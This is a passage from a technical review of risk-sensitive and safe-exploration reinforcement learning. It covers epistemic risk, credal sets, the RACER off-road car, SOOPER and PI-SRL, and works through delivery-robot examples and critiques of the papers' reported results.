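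For this reason, Zeng and Dixit let the real robot find the best policy by trial and error, which means that it explores on hardware again. The robot tries each of the three policies briefly, then favours the one with the highest reward plus a bonus for policies it has tried less often. It settled on the risk-neutral policy on flat ground and the 25% policy on the ramp, both within about two minutes. On the grass, the robot had stayed on its feet most often with the 5% policy, but it ruled that policy out because it walked faster and earned more reward with the other two. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that this selection method ignores the risk of failure and so does not favour safer policies with lower rewards.

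## Risk about what the agent does not know

Most of the methods so far measure risk from outcomes the agent has already experienced or an engineer has put into a model. In *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019) instead apply exponential utility to the agent's ignorance of its environment. They argue that this makes more sense for autonomous driving, where "systems are nearly deterministic" and most uncertainty comes from a lack of information about the environment.

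The claim is plausible for the car and the road. A car that turns its wheels by a given angle at a given speed follows nearly the same path every time, and a pothole stays where it is. Traffic is harder to predict. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) assumes the opposite, that outcomes in traffic are random because other road users behave unpredictably. A pedestrian may know that she is about to step into the road, but the car does not. Because it meets a different pedestrian at every crossing, it can learn from more driving how often people step out, but not whether the next one will.

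### Utility of outcomes and utility of averages

Suppose the agent considers several possible worlds, each a complete Markov decision process with its own probabilities and rewards. Let b(w) be the probability that the agent gives to world w, and let E_w be an average over the chance events in that world. One formula applies the utility to every outcome:

(1/β) log Σ b(w) E_w[exp(βR)]

The other averages the return within each world first and applies the utility to those averages:

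(1/β) log Σ b(w) exp(β E_w[R])

The delivery robot's route B returns −20 on 5% of trips and 12 on the rest. Suppose there is also a route E, through a new passage, where every trip returns 12 if the floor is sound and −20 if it has a hole that the robot's sensors cannot detect. The robot is 95% sure that the floor is sound, so for a single trip it gives both routes a 95% chance of returning 12 and a 5% chance of returning −20. The table gives the values of both routes at β = −0.1, and adds a version of route B in which the robot thinks that collision rates of 0% and 10% are equally likely.

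| Route | Mean return | Utility of each outcome | Utility of each world's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, collision rate known to be 5% | 10.4 | 4.22 | 10.4 |
| B, collision rate either 0% or 10% | 10.4 | 4.22 | 10.27 |
| E, always 12 or always −20 | 10.4 | 4.22 | 4.22 |

The formula for outcomes penalises chance and ignorance equally. It lowers the value even of route E, where nothing is left to chance, so Eriksson and Dimitrakakis are wrong to write that it is sensitive only to chance. The formula for averages is sensitive only to ignorance, so it doesn't protect against a known danger. A robot that uses it chooses route B over the sure 10 points of route A, and has a collision on one trip in twenty. Even when the robot doesn't know whether the collision rate is 0% or 10%, the formula subtracts only 0.13 points.

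An engineer can also set the two attitudes separately, by computing a certainty equivalent C_w for each world with one parameter, β₁, and combining these values with another, β₂:

(1/β₂) log Σ b(w) exp(β₂C_w)

If β₁ and β₂ are equal, this is the formula for outcomes. As β₁ approaches 0, it becomes the formula for averages.

### The price of never finding out

The difference between routes B and E matters most when the robot has many trips to make, because every trip on route B carries the same risk, while one trip on route E shows whether the floor is sound. If the robot has 100 deliveries and tries route E on the first, it has a 95% chance of finding a sound floor and earning 1,200 points in total. Otherwise it loses 20 points, takes route A for the other 99 trips and ends with 970. The mean is 1,188.5, compared with 1,000 for always taking route A. The trial has a 5% chance of causing one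 accident, whereas 100 trips on route B cause five on average.

A robot with β = −0.1 that judges each trip separately never takes route E, because 4.22 is less than 10. It gives up an average of 188.5 points and never finds out whether the floor was sound. It still avoids route E if it plans all 100 trips together, because the certainty equivalent of trying the route once is 999.96, just short of the sure total of 1,000. Adding more trips would not change the decision, because the possible loss is 30 points and 0.05 × exp(3) is slightly more than 1, so no later gain can make up for it. At β = −0.09, the certainty equivalent rises to 1,003.3 and the robot tries the route.

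These figures assume that the robot can continue after a fall. If the fall wrecks the robot, the mean of the trial is 1,139. That is still above 1,000, but few owners would judge the gamble by its mean.

Reversing the sign of β turns the same formula into a method of exploration. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (O'Donoghue, 2023) gives the agent an exponential utility that makes uncertainty about the world attractive. Suppose the robot thinks there's a 20% chance of a hole in the floor. The mean return of one trip on route E is then 5.6, so a risk-neutral robot that judges each trip separately never tries the route, although trying it once would raise its average total over 100 trips to 1,154. With β = 0.2, the robot values a single trip at 10.9 and tries it.

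O'Donoghue sets β through a game between two players. One looks for the policy with the highest optimistic value, and the other chooses the β that makes this value as low as possible, so the agent is no more optimistic than it needs to be. The method builds on an earlier algorithm of his, whose total regret is guaranteed to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. The new agent learned faster than other exploration methods on DeepSea, a difficult simulated test, and also did better on Atari games. But it learns quickly by going where it knows least, which a cautious owner would want to prevent.

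### Planning for several worlds at once

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis compute a risk-averse policy from a list of possible worlds as follows:

1. For each world, calculate the value Q_w(s, a) of every action in every state, assuming that the agent follows its present policy afterwards.
2. In each state, choose the action with the highest average utility, Σ b(w)U(Q_w(s, a)), where U(x) = exp(βx)/β.
3. Recalculate every world's values under the new choices, and repeat until the policy stops changing.

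The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so it needs a single policy for all of them. The calculation treats the agent's belief as fixed, so it leaves out anything the agent might learn during the run. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis explain that accounting for this learning is generally intractable, because the number of policies that adapt to new observations grows exponentially with the length of the run. With the belief fixed and β = −0.1, their procedure would choose route A over route E on every trip.

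The second algorithm uses a neural network for problems with continuous states. It draws possible worlds from the agent's belief, simulates the policy in each, and gives more weight to worlds where the policy does badly. In the route E example, the world with the hole has a probability of 5% but receives 56% of the weight. The agent then follows the improved policy for one real episode and updates its belief. The algorithm has to average many simulated runs within each world before it applies the exponential. With only one run per world, it would use the formula for outcomes instead.

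They tested the first algorithm on a small grid where stepping into water ended the episode with a reward of −10 and every ordinary step had a reward of −0.1. To keep the agent uncertain, they added a second, very similar grid with the goal in a different place. They counted falls into the water throughout about 100 learning runs. Risk-seeking agents had more regret, but the behaviour of risk-averse and risk-neutral agents was "almost identical", with a minor difference in the number of falls. One likely reason is that the agent started with the same belief about every square, so before its first fall it had no grounds for treating water as more dangerous than floor.

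In the second test, a stopping problem, an investor could take an offer at once or wait while its value doubled or halved, without knowing which of three probabilities governed the changes. An agent with β = −0.001 was overly cautious, while agents with β = −0.01 and −0.1 behaved much like a risk-neutral one. A β closer to 0 should mean less caution, so these differences probably reflect noisy training.

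Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2020) replaced these experiments in a conference paper with the same title. They placed the agent in a randomly chosen environment at the start of every episode without telling it which one. In one task, the agent had to travel along a chain of states without falling back to the start. All the methods found the same behaviour when there was only one environment, but only the new algorithm found a good risk-averse policy when there were several. Because the environment is chosen at random, the agent starts every episode not knowing which one it is in, no matter how long it trains. But over many episodes, this ignorance has much the same effect as chance, as it does for a car that keeps meeting new pedestrians.

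### Fewer crashes on a simulated highway

Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) provide clearer evidence in *SENTINEL* that aversion to ignorance can reduce accidents during learning. They applied CVaR twice, first to the chance events within each possible world and then across the worlds, which they represented by four neural networks trained on different parts of the data. They compared this *composite* risk with an additive version, which they prove amounts to an ordinary average across worlds, so the additive agent is averse to chance but neutral about ignorance.

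In a simulation of a five-lane highway with ten other vehicles, the agent with composite risk had an average of 341 crashes (standard error 44) over 20 training runs. The additive agent had 646 (128), and a risk-neutral agent with the same four networks had 617 (100). Aversion to chance alone made no clear difference. Adding aversion to ignorance nearly halved the number of crashes, though 341 would still be far too many for a real car. The average return also rose slightly, from 26.6 for the risk-neutral agent to 27.4, partly because the reward penalised unsafe driving. The highway may have suited this approach better than the grid because a neural network can apply what it learned from a crash to similar situations.

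An agent that learns from a fixed dataset loses less by being cautious about what it doesn't know, because it can't try new actions while learning anyway. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) applies a single risk measure to a belief about the world in this setting. In one illustration, the action in the dataset with the highest average value had highly variable results. An agent that maximised CVaR for the worst 10% of outcomes avoided both this action and actions missing from the dataset, without a separate penalty for unfamiliar actions.

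### A shortcut with too few observations

An agent's belief has to start from some probability, such as the 95% confidence in the floor on route E, but a robot in a new building may have no good reason to choose any particular figure. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a single figure by using a *credal set*, which contains every probability that is plausible given the data. The agent then prepares for the worst probability in the set.

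To build the set, they compare how well different crash probabilities explain the record. If a car has entered a cell of the map k times and crashed c times, the estimate that fits best is c/k. Another probability p stays in the set if it makes the record at least α times as likely as the best estimate does, where they use α = 0.15. With no crashes on record, the condition is (1 − p)ᵏ ≥ α, so the highest plausible crash probability is

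1 − α^(1/k)

This is 85% after one observation, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. The best estimate is 0 in all three cases.

Their larger driving task uses a map of 100 × 120 cells with a belt of 329 hazardous cells across a pass. Each entry into one of these cells has a 1.2% chance of causing a crash. The shortcut through the belt takes 91 steps, twelve of them into hazardous cells, and ends in a crash about 13.5% of the time. Its mean return is 169.4, while a safe detour of 136 steps always returns 164. Runs that crash return about −85 on average, so an agent that knew the true probabilities and maximised CVaR for the worst 10% of runs would take the detour.

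Löhr and colleagues gave three agents the same fixed record and let each plan a route. The risk-neutral agent always took the shortcut. An agent that maximised CVaR but relied on the best estimates also always took it with up to 67 observations of each hazardous cell. With 90 observations it still crossed the belt in 73% of the trials, and it was safe only with 167 or more. The third agent, which combined CVaR with the credal sets, took the detour from the first observation onwards and never crashed.

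The second agent makes this mistake even though, at 67 observations per cell, the whole record contains about 265 crashes on average. The agent estimates each cell separately, and each cell still has a 45% chance of a clean record. It can therefore plan a path through cells with few or no recorded crashes, although they are as dangerous as the others. For a path of twelve clean cells, the best estimate of the crash probability is 0, but the credal sets allow values up to 29%. An agent that knew that all the hazardous cells were alike could pool their records and would need far fewer observations. Without this knowledge, an agent can use credal sets to plan for the worst case in each cell.

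The result also depends on how well the agent knows the detour. The record contains 10,000 observations of every safe cell, which keeps the worst plausible crash probability of the detour at 2.5%. With 1,000 observations per cell it would be 23%, and the worst 10% of runs would then all count as crashes. If the agent knew equally little about every cell, a longer route would have more places to crash, so the set could make the shortcut the better choice. The result also depends on α, because the set contains only the best estimate at α = 1 and grows to include every probability as α approaches 0.

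Caution lowers the mean return more on some maps than on others. The detour lowers it by about 3% here, but by 31% on Löhr and colleagues' smaller map, from 20.4 to 14. The loss would also be larger if the hazard were harmless. The shortcut on the larger map would then return 209 on every run, and the cautious agent would lose 45 points each time without learning that the shortcut was safe.

A credal set would help the delivery robot after 20 trips on route B without a collision, when risk aversion alone still gives the route a value of 12. With α = 0.15 and β = −0.1, using the worst plausible collision rate lowers this value to 0.6, so the robot keeps to route A. One trip on route E was enough for the robot to judge that route because it assumed every trip would go the same way. Without that assumption, it would need about 200 trips without a collision to prefer route B. The robot would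 not make those trips itself, so someone else would have to collect the data.

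## A small car that learned to drive fast on real ground

Löhr and colleagues could measure ignorance by counting how often a car had entered each cell of a map, but that doesn't work when speed, tilt and direction vary continuously. In *RACER* (Risk-sensitive Actor Critic with Epistemic Robustness), Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained several neural networks and treated disagreement between them as a sign of ignorance. They wanted to reduce crashes during training as well as afterwards, and tested the method on a real one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car that learned to drive fast outdoors by trial and error.

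### A critic that can represent a rare crash

The critic, which estimates the value of actions, divides possible returns into fixed bins and assigns a probability to each. After each step, it multiplies the returns predicted for the next state by the discount factor and adds the reward just received. It then moves its prediction for the present state towards the result. The new returns usually fall between two bins, so the program splits their probability between the two. With bins one point apart, a return of 3.4 gives 60% of its probability to the bin at 3 and 40% to the bin at 4.

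Bins can represent a crash as a small, separate group of returns far below the usual ones, which the normal distribution in Yang and colleagues' WCSAC cannot do. On the delivery robot's route B, the worst 5% of trips average −20, but a normal distribution with the route's mean and variance would give about −4.

The actor maximises the CVaR of the predicted return. To calculate it for the worst 10%, the program starts at the lowest bin, works upwards until it has collected 10% of the probability, and averages those returns. It also calculates how a small change in steering or speed would affect this average, and adjusts the actor to raise it. Like most agents of this kind, RACER applies CVaR again in every state.

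### Disagreement as risk

A single prediction doesn't show how much data it is based on. RACER therefore trains several critics independently on the same experience. Their predictions should be similar for situations the car has met often, but may differ for others. RACER combines the predicted distributions into an equally weighted mixture, and the actor maximises the mixture's CVaR.

Suppose two critics evaluate a fast corner that returns 10 if the car stays upright and −20 if it rolls over. The table shows the CVaR for the worst 10%.

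| Rollover probability, critics 1 and 2 | CVaR, critic 1 | CVaR, critic 2 | Average of the two CVaRs | CVaR of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 10% | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 0% and 20% | 10 | −20 | −5 | −20 |
| 0% and 10% | 10 | −20 | −5 | −5 |

The second row can be worked out from 100 outcomes per critic. The average of the CVaRs uses the ten worst outcomes from each critic, which are ten 10s and ten −20s. The CVaR of the mixture uses the twenty worst of all 200, which are all rollovers. The twenty worst overall can never have a higher average than ten from each critic, so the CVaR of a mixture is at most the average of its members' CVaRs. Stachowicz and Levine state this as a theorem. The theorem is correct, but their printed proof treats mixing two predictions as if it were averaging two returns, which would turn 10 and −20 into a certain −5.

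The first two rows have the same mixture, with a 10% chance of a rollover, so the actor avoids a corner where all the critics predict danger just as much as one where their predictions differ. In this respect RACER resembles the formula that applies utility to every outcome. The differences between the critics' predictions should shrink as training continues, though.

In the third row, the critics disagree but the last two columns are equal. Stachowicz and Levine construct a similar example. They also prove that the gap between the two columns is at most the average distance between each critic's worst outcomes and those of the mixture. They measure this distance by how much probability would have to move and how far. The distance is 15 in both the second and third rows, but the gap is 15 in the second and 0 in the third. They found that the gap followed the distance closely for randomly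 generated mixtures of normal distributions.

Stachowicz and Levine illustrate the effect with a simulated rollover. Shortly before the car rolled, only one critic predicted the danger. The mean of the combined prediction stayed high, but the CVaR dropped immediately. In another example, the car began to tip and the policy recovered by steering downhill, in the direction of the roll, as experienced off-road drivers do. These are hand-picked examples, so they show how the method can work but not how often it does.

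Critics that have learned only from safe driving may also all be wrong in the same way. As a second safeguard, RACER trains every critic to spread its predictions more widely for speeds above the current limit and more narrowly for speeds within it. RACER therefore treats speeds the car has not been allowed to try as uncertain, even if the critics agree.

### A speed limit that rises with confidence

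The actor controls the steering angle and a target speed. The program starts with a low upper limit on the speed and adjusts it during training. If the actor's output is a speed a, the car receives

μ + η tanh((a − μ)/η)

where μ is the middle of the allowed range and η is half its width. Suppose the range is 0 to 2 metres per second. An output of 1.2 then gives a target speed of 1.20, while an output of 3 gives only 1.96. If the upper limit rises to 3, the first still gives 1.20 but the second now gives 2.64. Raising the limit therefore hardly changes what the car has already learned to do at low speed.

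The program raises the speed limit when doing so would increase the CVaR of the car's actions. Driving faster earns more reward, so the limit tends to rise. It stops rising when the critics predict crashes at higher speeds or their predictions at those speeds are too uncertain. In simulation, the limit rose slowly and levelled off near the top of the range.

RACER therefore changes the criterion and also restricts the available actions. The restriction matters most at the beginning, when the critics have too little data to predict danger reliably. The car's safety then depends on the engineer's knowledge that slow driving is usually safe, which is the kind of outside knowledge García and Fernández considered necessary.

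### Twenty minutes on a figure-eight course

The real car followed checkpoints around a figure-eight course on uneven ground. The agent received measurements of the car's speed, rotation and acceleration, along with GPS-based directions and distances to the next two checkpoints. It had no camera images, so it could not see a bump ahead. The reward was the component of the car's velocity towards the next checkpoint. For example, a car driving at 3 metres per second, at 60 degrees to that direction, would earn 1.5. The car drove continuously, and a person reset it only after a serious failure.

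Stachowicz and Levine trained the car for about 20 minutes and compared it with FastRLAP, the earlier system by Stachowicz and colleagues. FastRLAP uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used risk-neutral algorithm.

| Result | FastRLAP | RACER |
|---|---|---|
| Failures during training | 4 | 2 |
| Failures above 2 metres per second | 2 | 0 |
| Final speed (metres per second) | 2.92 | 3.32 |
| Lap time (seconds) | 5.9 | 5.2 |

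The last two rows measure the same result, since speed is lap length divided by lap time. Multiplying the two gives a lap of about 17 metres. RACER's final speed was 14% higher.

The difference in failures is too small to be convincing. If both methods had the same crash rate and drove for the same time, six crashes would be split four to two or more unevenly in 69% of experiments. One method would have both high-speed crashes half the time. Stachowicz and Levine report no repeated runs or margins of error for the real car. They write that RACER cut failures during training by more than half, but their table shows exactly half.

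The experiment also does not show which part of RACER helped, because FastRLAP had neither the CVaR objective nor the adaptive speed limit. Stachowicz and Levine credit the limit with moving the failures to low speeds, where they are less likely to damage the car. This is plausible, because the car cannot crash at high speed while the limit keeps it slow.

Small cars can also explore in simulation. In *Accelerating Real-World Overtaking in F1TENTH Racing Employing Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2025), researchers trained a car on the same F1TENTH platform in a simulator before racing it on a real track. They reduced its top speed from 2 to 1.5 metres per second for the real tests, and it overtook successfully in 87% of them. Stachowicz and Levine's car had to drive on rough ground, which they consider difficult to model by hand.

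### A quarter of a million steps in simulation

The evidence from simulation is stronger. Stachowicz and Levine trained a simulated off-road vehicle for 250,000 steps on flat ground and on randomly generated bumpy ground, with five random seeds for each method. A rollover counted as a failure and ended the episode. Speeds are in metres per second at the end of training, and failures are totals over all of training.

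| Method | Failures, flat | Speed, flat | Failures, bumpy | Speed, bumpy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 273 | 5.93 | 315 | 4.24 |
| Safety critic | 245 | 5.91 | 265 | 3.99 |
| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without adaptive limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

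RACER had 76% fewer rollovers than SAC on flat ground and 72% fewer on bumpy ground. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs, which on flat ground had a standard deviation of 4 for RACER and 35 for SAC. The speed advantage is less certain, especially on bumpy ground, where RACER was only about 8% faster.

The constrained methods did little to prevent rollovers during training. A Lagrange multiplier reduced them by 5% on flat ground and 13% on bumpy ground. The safety critic, which estimates the probability of staying safe and rejects actions that look too dangerous, did somewhat better. It may have been at a disadvantage, because its inventors meant it to learn from unsafe data before the agent started its task, and it had no such data here. WCSAC was unstable, and its final speed on flat ground varied between runs by more than the average speed.

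In a third test, a simulated running robot had to stay upright. RACER failed 11 times and SAC failed 152 times. WCSAC failed 14 times, but its average speed was 0.03 metres per second, so it avoided falling mainly by standing still. MPPI, a method that plans ahead with a learned model, failed once. The table lists the same speed and standard deviation for MPPI as for RACER, 9.61 and 1.17, so one pair is probably a copying error. On the driving tasks, MPPI did much worse than RACER.

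The last two rows of the table show what happened when Stachowicz and Levine removed one part of RACER at a time. Including epistemic uncertainty reduced rollovers by 43% on flat ground and 39% on bumpy ground, and including the adaptive limits reduced them by 36% and 34%. Without the limits, the car learned to drive fast sooner but had many more failures early in training. Even with one part missing, RACER had fewer than half as many rollovers as SAC, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the remaining parts, including CVaR.

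Stachowicz and Levine state that removing epistemic uncertainty also lowered the final speed. Their table supports this only on flat ground. On bumpy ground, the speed was 4.59 with epistemic uncertainty and 4.60 without it.

### Fewer crashes and higher speed

A cautious car need not end up slower. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that crashes made learning harder for the risk-neutral agents. A standard critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the results, so if its prediction is off by 30 points because of an unforeseen rollover, that single error counts as much as 900 errors of one point each. The network then uses much of its capacity to fit these rare events and has less for telling ordinary actions apart. An agent that crashes less can therefore learn to drive well sooner.

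The RACER paper presents this as a hypothesis and does not test it separately. Rollovers also interrupt driving, so an agent that has fewer of them may get more practice at high speed. The number of crashes cannot be the whole explanation, because RACER without adaptive limits had about 50% more rollovers than the full version but reached a slightly higher final speed on both kinds of ground.

More caution made the car faster only up to a point. Stachowicz and Levine varied the share of outcomes that the CVaR averages over, from all of them (risk-neutral) to the worst 1%. With the worst 10%, the car was faster than the risk-neutral version and had far fewer failures. With the worst 5% or less, it had even fewer failures but became much slower.

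A likely reason is that when CVaR averages only a very small share of the worst outcomes, one critic's low estimate of the chance of a crash can decide the result. Suppose one of two critics gives a 2% probability to a rollover in the fast corner and the other gives none. The mixture then contains a 1% chance of a rollover. For the worst 10% of outcomes, the CVaR is 7, moderately below the 10 it would be without that risk. For the worst 1%, it is −20, as if the car were certain to roll over. Because the same measure controls the speed limit, the car also loses the chance to test whether the estimate was right.

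### What the method needs

RACER requires some region of the action space that is safe from the start. Driving slowly usually meets this condition, and in many tasks doing nothing does too. Starting slowly would not work for an aircraft that stalls at low speed. If an engineer chose the wrong starting region, RACER would give little protection until its critics had improved.

The method also does not guarantee that failures will stay below a given number. Stachowicz and Levine say they wanted to reduce failures enough for the car to learn the best final policy, not to provide a true safety constraint, which they consider necessary for full-size autonomous vehicles. They expect that eliminating failures would take more knowledge of the task. On flat ground in simulation, RACER still rolled over about once every 3,600 steps, which would be unacceptable for a car with passengers.

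A 17-metre lap is also a narrow test. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) notes that algorithms that do well in semi-structured test areas may fail in the more varied real world. It studies fast off-road driving for miles at a time, in which the vehicle uses uncertainty to decide when to slow down.

### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the real-car experiment by October 2026. The method called RACER in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) is unrelated. It trains an agent against an opponent that disturbs it, and penalises the opponent for disturbing the agent when the agent is already in danger.

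Other researchers have used ensembles in similar ways, sometimes on real machines. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) started with recorded real trajectories and then let the agent continue learning. One version required every critic in the ensemble to predict that the agent would respect the safety limit, while another used only the critics' average prediction. The first version stayed safe throughout training and improved on the original policy, while the second had higher safety costs during training. This supports the idea that disagreement among critics is a useful sign of danger, at least when they start with some relevant data.

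Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, combined an ensemble with CVaR for a simulated car. They average the critics' CVaRs instead of mixing their predictions. In the example with rollover probabilities of 0% and 20%, their actor would receive a value of −5, not −20. They use the critics' disagreement separately, in a safety filter that changes the chosen action when the car would come too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. The filter enforces a larger margin when the critics are more uncertain. They also add a fixed network with random values to every critic, so that the critics' predictions still differ where they have little data.

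They tested each method on 600 runs through junctions without traffic lights. DSAC, an earlier distributional method, collided on 14.7% of runs. Their ensemble without the filter reduced this to 10.5%, and the complete system to 3.7%. Applying the filter to every action cut collisions to 2.8%, but the car then failed to finish within 20 seconds on 27.8% of runs, compared with 4.7% for the complete system. So most of the improvement in safety came from the filter, while the uncertainty estimate helped keep the car moving. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* extends this system with a learned correction for errors in the filter's model of the car, again in simulation.

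Combining CVaR with SAC can cause a problem that these tests do not isolate. SAC gives the agent a bonus for varying its actions, and its critics often add this bonus to the predicted return, as Yu and colleagues' critics do. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) warns that applying a risk measure to this sum can worsen performance, because a low exploration bonus is not a danger. It recommends estimating the rewards and the bonus separately and applying the risk measure only to the rewards.

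An ensemble does not make exploration safe if another part of the algorithm seeks out uncertainty. ORAC had the most unsafe training events in the traffic tests by Li, Kooij and Spaan. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) explains that ORAC combines an ensemble of cost critics and a CVaR penalty with a separate optimistic policy for exploring. An ensemble can also help a driving agent decide when to consult an expert. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) bases this decision on how much the CVaR estimates differ across the ensemble.

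The real-car experiment closest to RACER is in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026). Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that already drives safely and tries to improve on it. An ensemble of models predicts how the car will move, and the more their predictions differ, the higher the estimated safety cost. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total would reach the safety limit, the cautious policy takes over. For example, with a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 4, the program would allow a new action with an estimated further cost of 5 but not one of 7.

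SOOPER also rewards uncertainty, so the car visits unfamiliar states as long as it can stay within the limit. The same uncertainty makes it hand over control sooner when those states might be dangerous. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. The second assumption is hard to verify for the practical version, which uses neural networks.

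The SOOPER experiment used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, making 60 decisions a second. The car started with a cautious policy from a simulator and continued learning on the real track. Over five random seeds, it satisfied the safety constraint throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of the original policy. This is better evidence of protection on a physical car than RACER's two failures against four, but SOOPER had an easier start because its car already had a policy that could drive safely, whereas RACER's began with a low speed limit and had to learn how to drive.

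## Learning with a safe fallback: a helicopter and a full-size car

SOOPER relied on a cautious policy that could already drive and was ready to take over. With such a fallback, an engineer can keep the objective unchanged and limit harm by restricting where the agent explores. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) describes an early method of this kind, PI-SRL (policy improvement through safe reinforcement learning). It starts from a controller that does the task safely but badly, and looks for improvements close to what that controller already does.

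### Copying a mediocre controller

The agent first learns to imitate the controller. It keeps a list of cases, each with a state, an action and an estimated value. In a new state, it finds the nearest state on the list. If the distance is at most θ, the new state counts as *known* and the agent takes the stored action. Otherwise the state is *unknown*, so the controller acts and the agent adds the state and the controller's action to the list. García and Fernández set θ to the average distance between consecutive states when the controller runs alone.

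A copy built only from a recording of the controller is easier to make, but it kept crashing a simulated helicopter, even with 600,000 cases from 100 flights. A copy makes small errors, which take it into states that the controller never visits and the recording doesn't cover. In PI-SRL, the copy flies while its list of cases is still growing. When its errors lead to an unknown state, the controller takes over and supplies the missing cases. With a limit of 49,735 cases, the copy flew without crashing, although its penalties were about 9% higher than the controller's.

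### Small changes in known states

In the second stage, the program estimates the value of each stored state from the returns that followed it. Then it repeats these steps:

1. In a known state, the agent takes the stored action plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ.
2. In an unknown state, the original controller acts until the agent is back in a known one.
3. After the run, the program compares the total return with the best so far. If it is more than 5% worse, the program discards the run.
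4. From the remaining runs, the program keeps a changed action if its temporal-difference error was positive. It also adds the unknown states as new cases and, when the list is full, deletes the cases that the agent uses least.

Step 4 ignores negative errors, which corresponds to κ = −1, the risk-seeking extreme of Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule. The caution comes from steps 1 and 2. Risk is 0 in a known state and 1 in an unknown one, and it is used only to choose which policy acts, not to change the value of any action. A criterion such as exponential utility leaves random exploratory actions in place, whereas PI-SRL allows them only in known states.

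A disadvantage of step 3 is that the agent rarely learns from crashes. A run that ends in a crash usually has a poor return, so the program discards it.

### Parking and hovering

In the parking task, a simulated car moved at a constant 1 metre per second and had to steer round an obstacle into a garage. The steering command lay between −1 and 1. García and Fernández ran each setting ten times.

With σ = 0.0009, the car never hit anything, but it parked hardly better than the original controller. With σ = 0.09, the average return rose from 4.75 to 6.1 per trial, and the car averaged 78.8 collisions in 500 trials, or about one every six trials. With σ = 0.9, the car collided far more often and the return fell.

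The better routes, as well as the noise, probably caused some of the collisions at σ = 0.09. The original controller drove the long way round the obstacle, but small changes can add up to a quite different route. In one run, the agent first cut closer to the obstacle, then found a shorter path on the other side, and by trial 200 had dropped the old path from its list.

The copy is safe only under the conditions in which it learned. The simulator added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the steering. When García and Fernández raised this to 0.3, the car kept colliding even with σ = 0. Worn steering or a wet road could have a similar effect on a real car.

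In the helicopter task, taken from the 2009 competition, the helicopter had to hover near a fixed point in wind for 6,000 steps. It crashed if, for example, it drifted more than 20 metres away or tilted more than 30 degrees. With σ = 0.0009, it did not crash in 5,000 flights, and its average return was about −36,000, compared with −78,000 for the original controller. With σ = 0.009, the return improved to about −15,100, but the helicopter crashed a few times. The competition's winning method had a slightly better return, about −14,300, but crashed considerably more often.

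Safe exploration helped more with hovering than with parking because the known states were far from the crash limits from the start. The helicopter also stays near the centre when it hovers well, whereas the car has to get close to an obstacle to park well.

García and Fernández recommend starting with a tiny σ and raising it until the policy is good enough or the damage is too high. On a real helicopter, an engineer might not discover that σ was too high until the helicopter crashed. The engineer also can't copy the value from another task, since the best setting was 0.00009 for balancing a pole and 90 for running a simulated company.

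### Unfamiliar states instead of variable returns

García and Fernández, like Geibel and Wysotzki, object to defining risk by the variance of the return or by its worst outcomes, because a policy with a small variance can still be very dangerous. The delivery robot's route past the open staircase is an example.

Geibel and Wysotzki instead define risk as the probability of reaching an error state, which has to be learned from failures. García and Fernández adapted that method to their tasks and started it from the same copy as PI-SRL. On the helicopter task, crashes became much rarer only after about 3,000 flights. In the company simulator, there were too few bankruptcies for the method to learn the risk at all. PI-SRL's measure requires no failures, because a state far from every stored case counts as risky from the start.

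Distance from known states is a crude measure of danger, however. A helicopter slightly above its usual height may be safe even though the state is unknown, while a car driving beside a wall in a known state may be one small steering error from a collision. García and Fernández acknowledge that the agent will often fail if the known region borders the dangerous one. They also assume that similar actions in similar states have similar effects, which is reasonable in open air but not at the top of a staircase, where a difference of a few centimetres can make a robot fall. They tested PI-SRL only in simulation.

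### Demonstrations in place of exploration

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had gone further in 2005, arguing in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a teacher's demonstration doesn't need to explore deliberately at all. They were responding to algorithms such as E3, which send the agent towards states that its model describes poorly. They point out that this could well crash an autonomous helicopter.

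A blog post, *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, summarises their method in four steps:

1. Record a person controlling the machine.
2. Use the recordings to build a model of how the machine moves.
3. Compute the best policy for this model.
4. Try the policy on the machine. If it works well, stop. Otherwise add the new data to the recordings and return to step 2.

The agent always does what currently looks best, yet it still collects the data it needs. If a policy does worse than the model predicted, it must have reached states where the model is wrong, and the flight provides data about exactly those states. The model doesn't have to be accurate anywhere else. Abbeel and Ng prove that the method eventually performs nearly as well as the teacher if the machine fits certain assumptions, such as linear dynamics.

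This removes deliberate exploration but not every dangerous trial. A policy that looks excellent in a faulty model may crash in step 4, and one crash can end the project.

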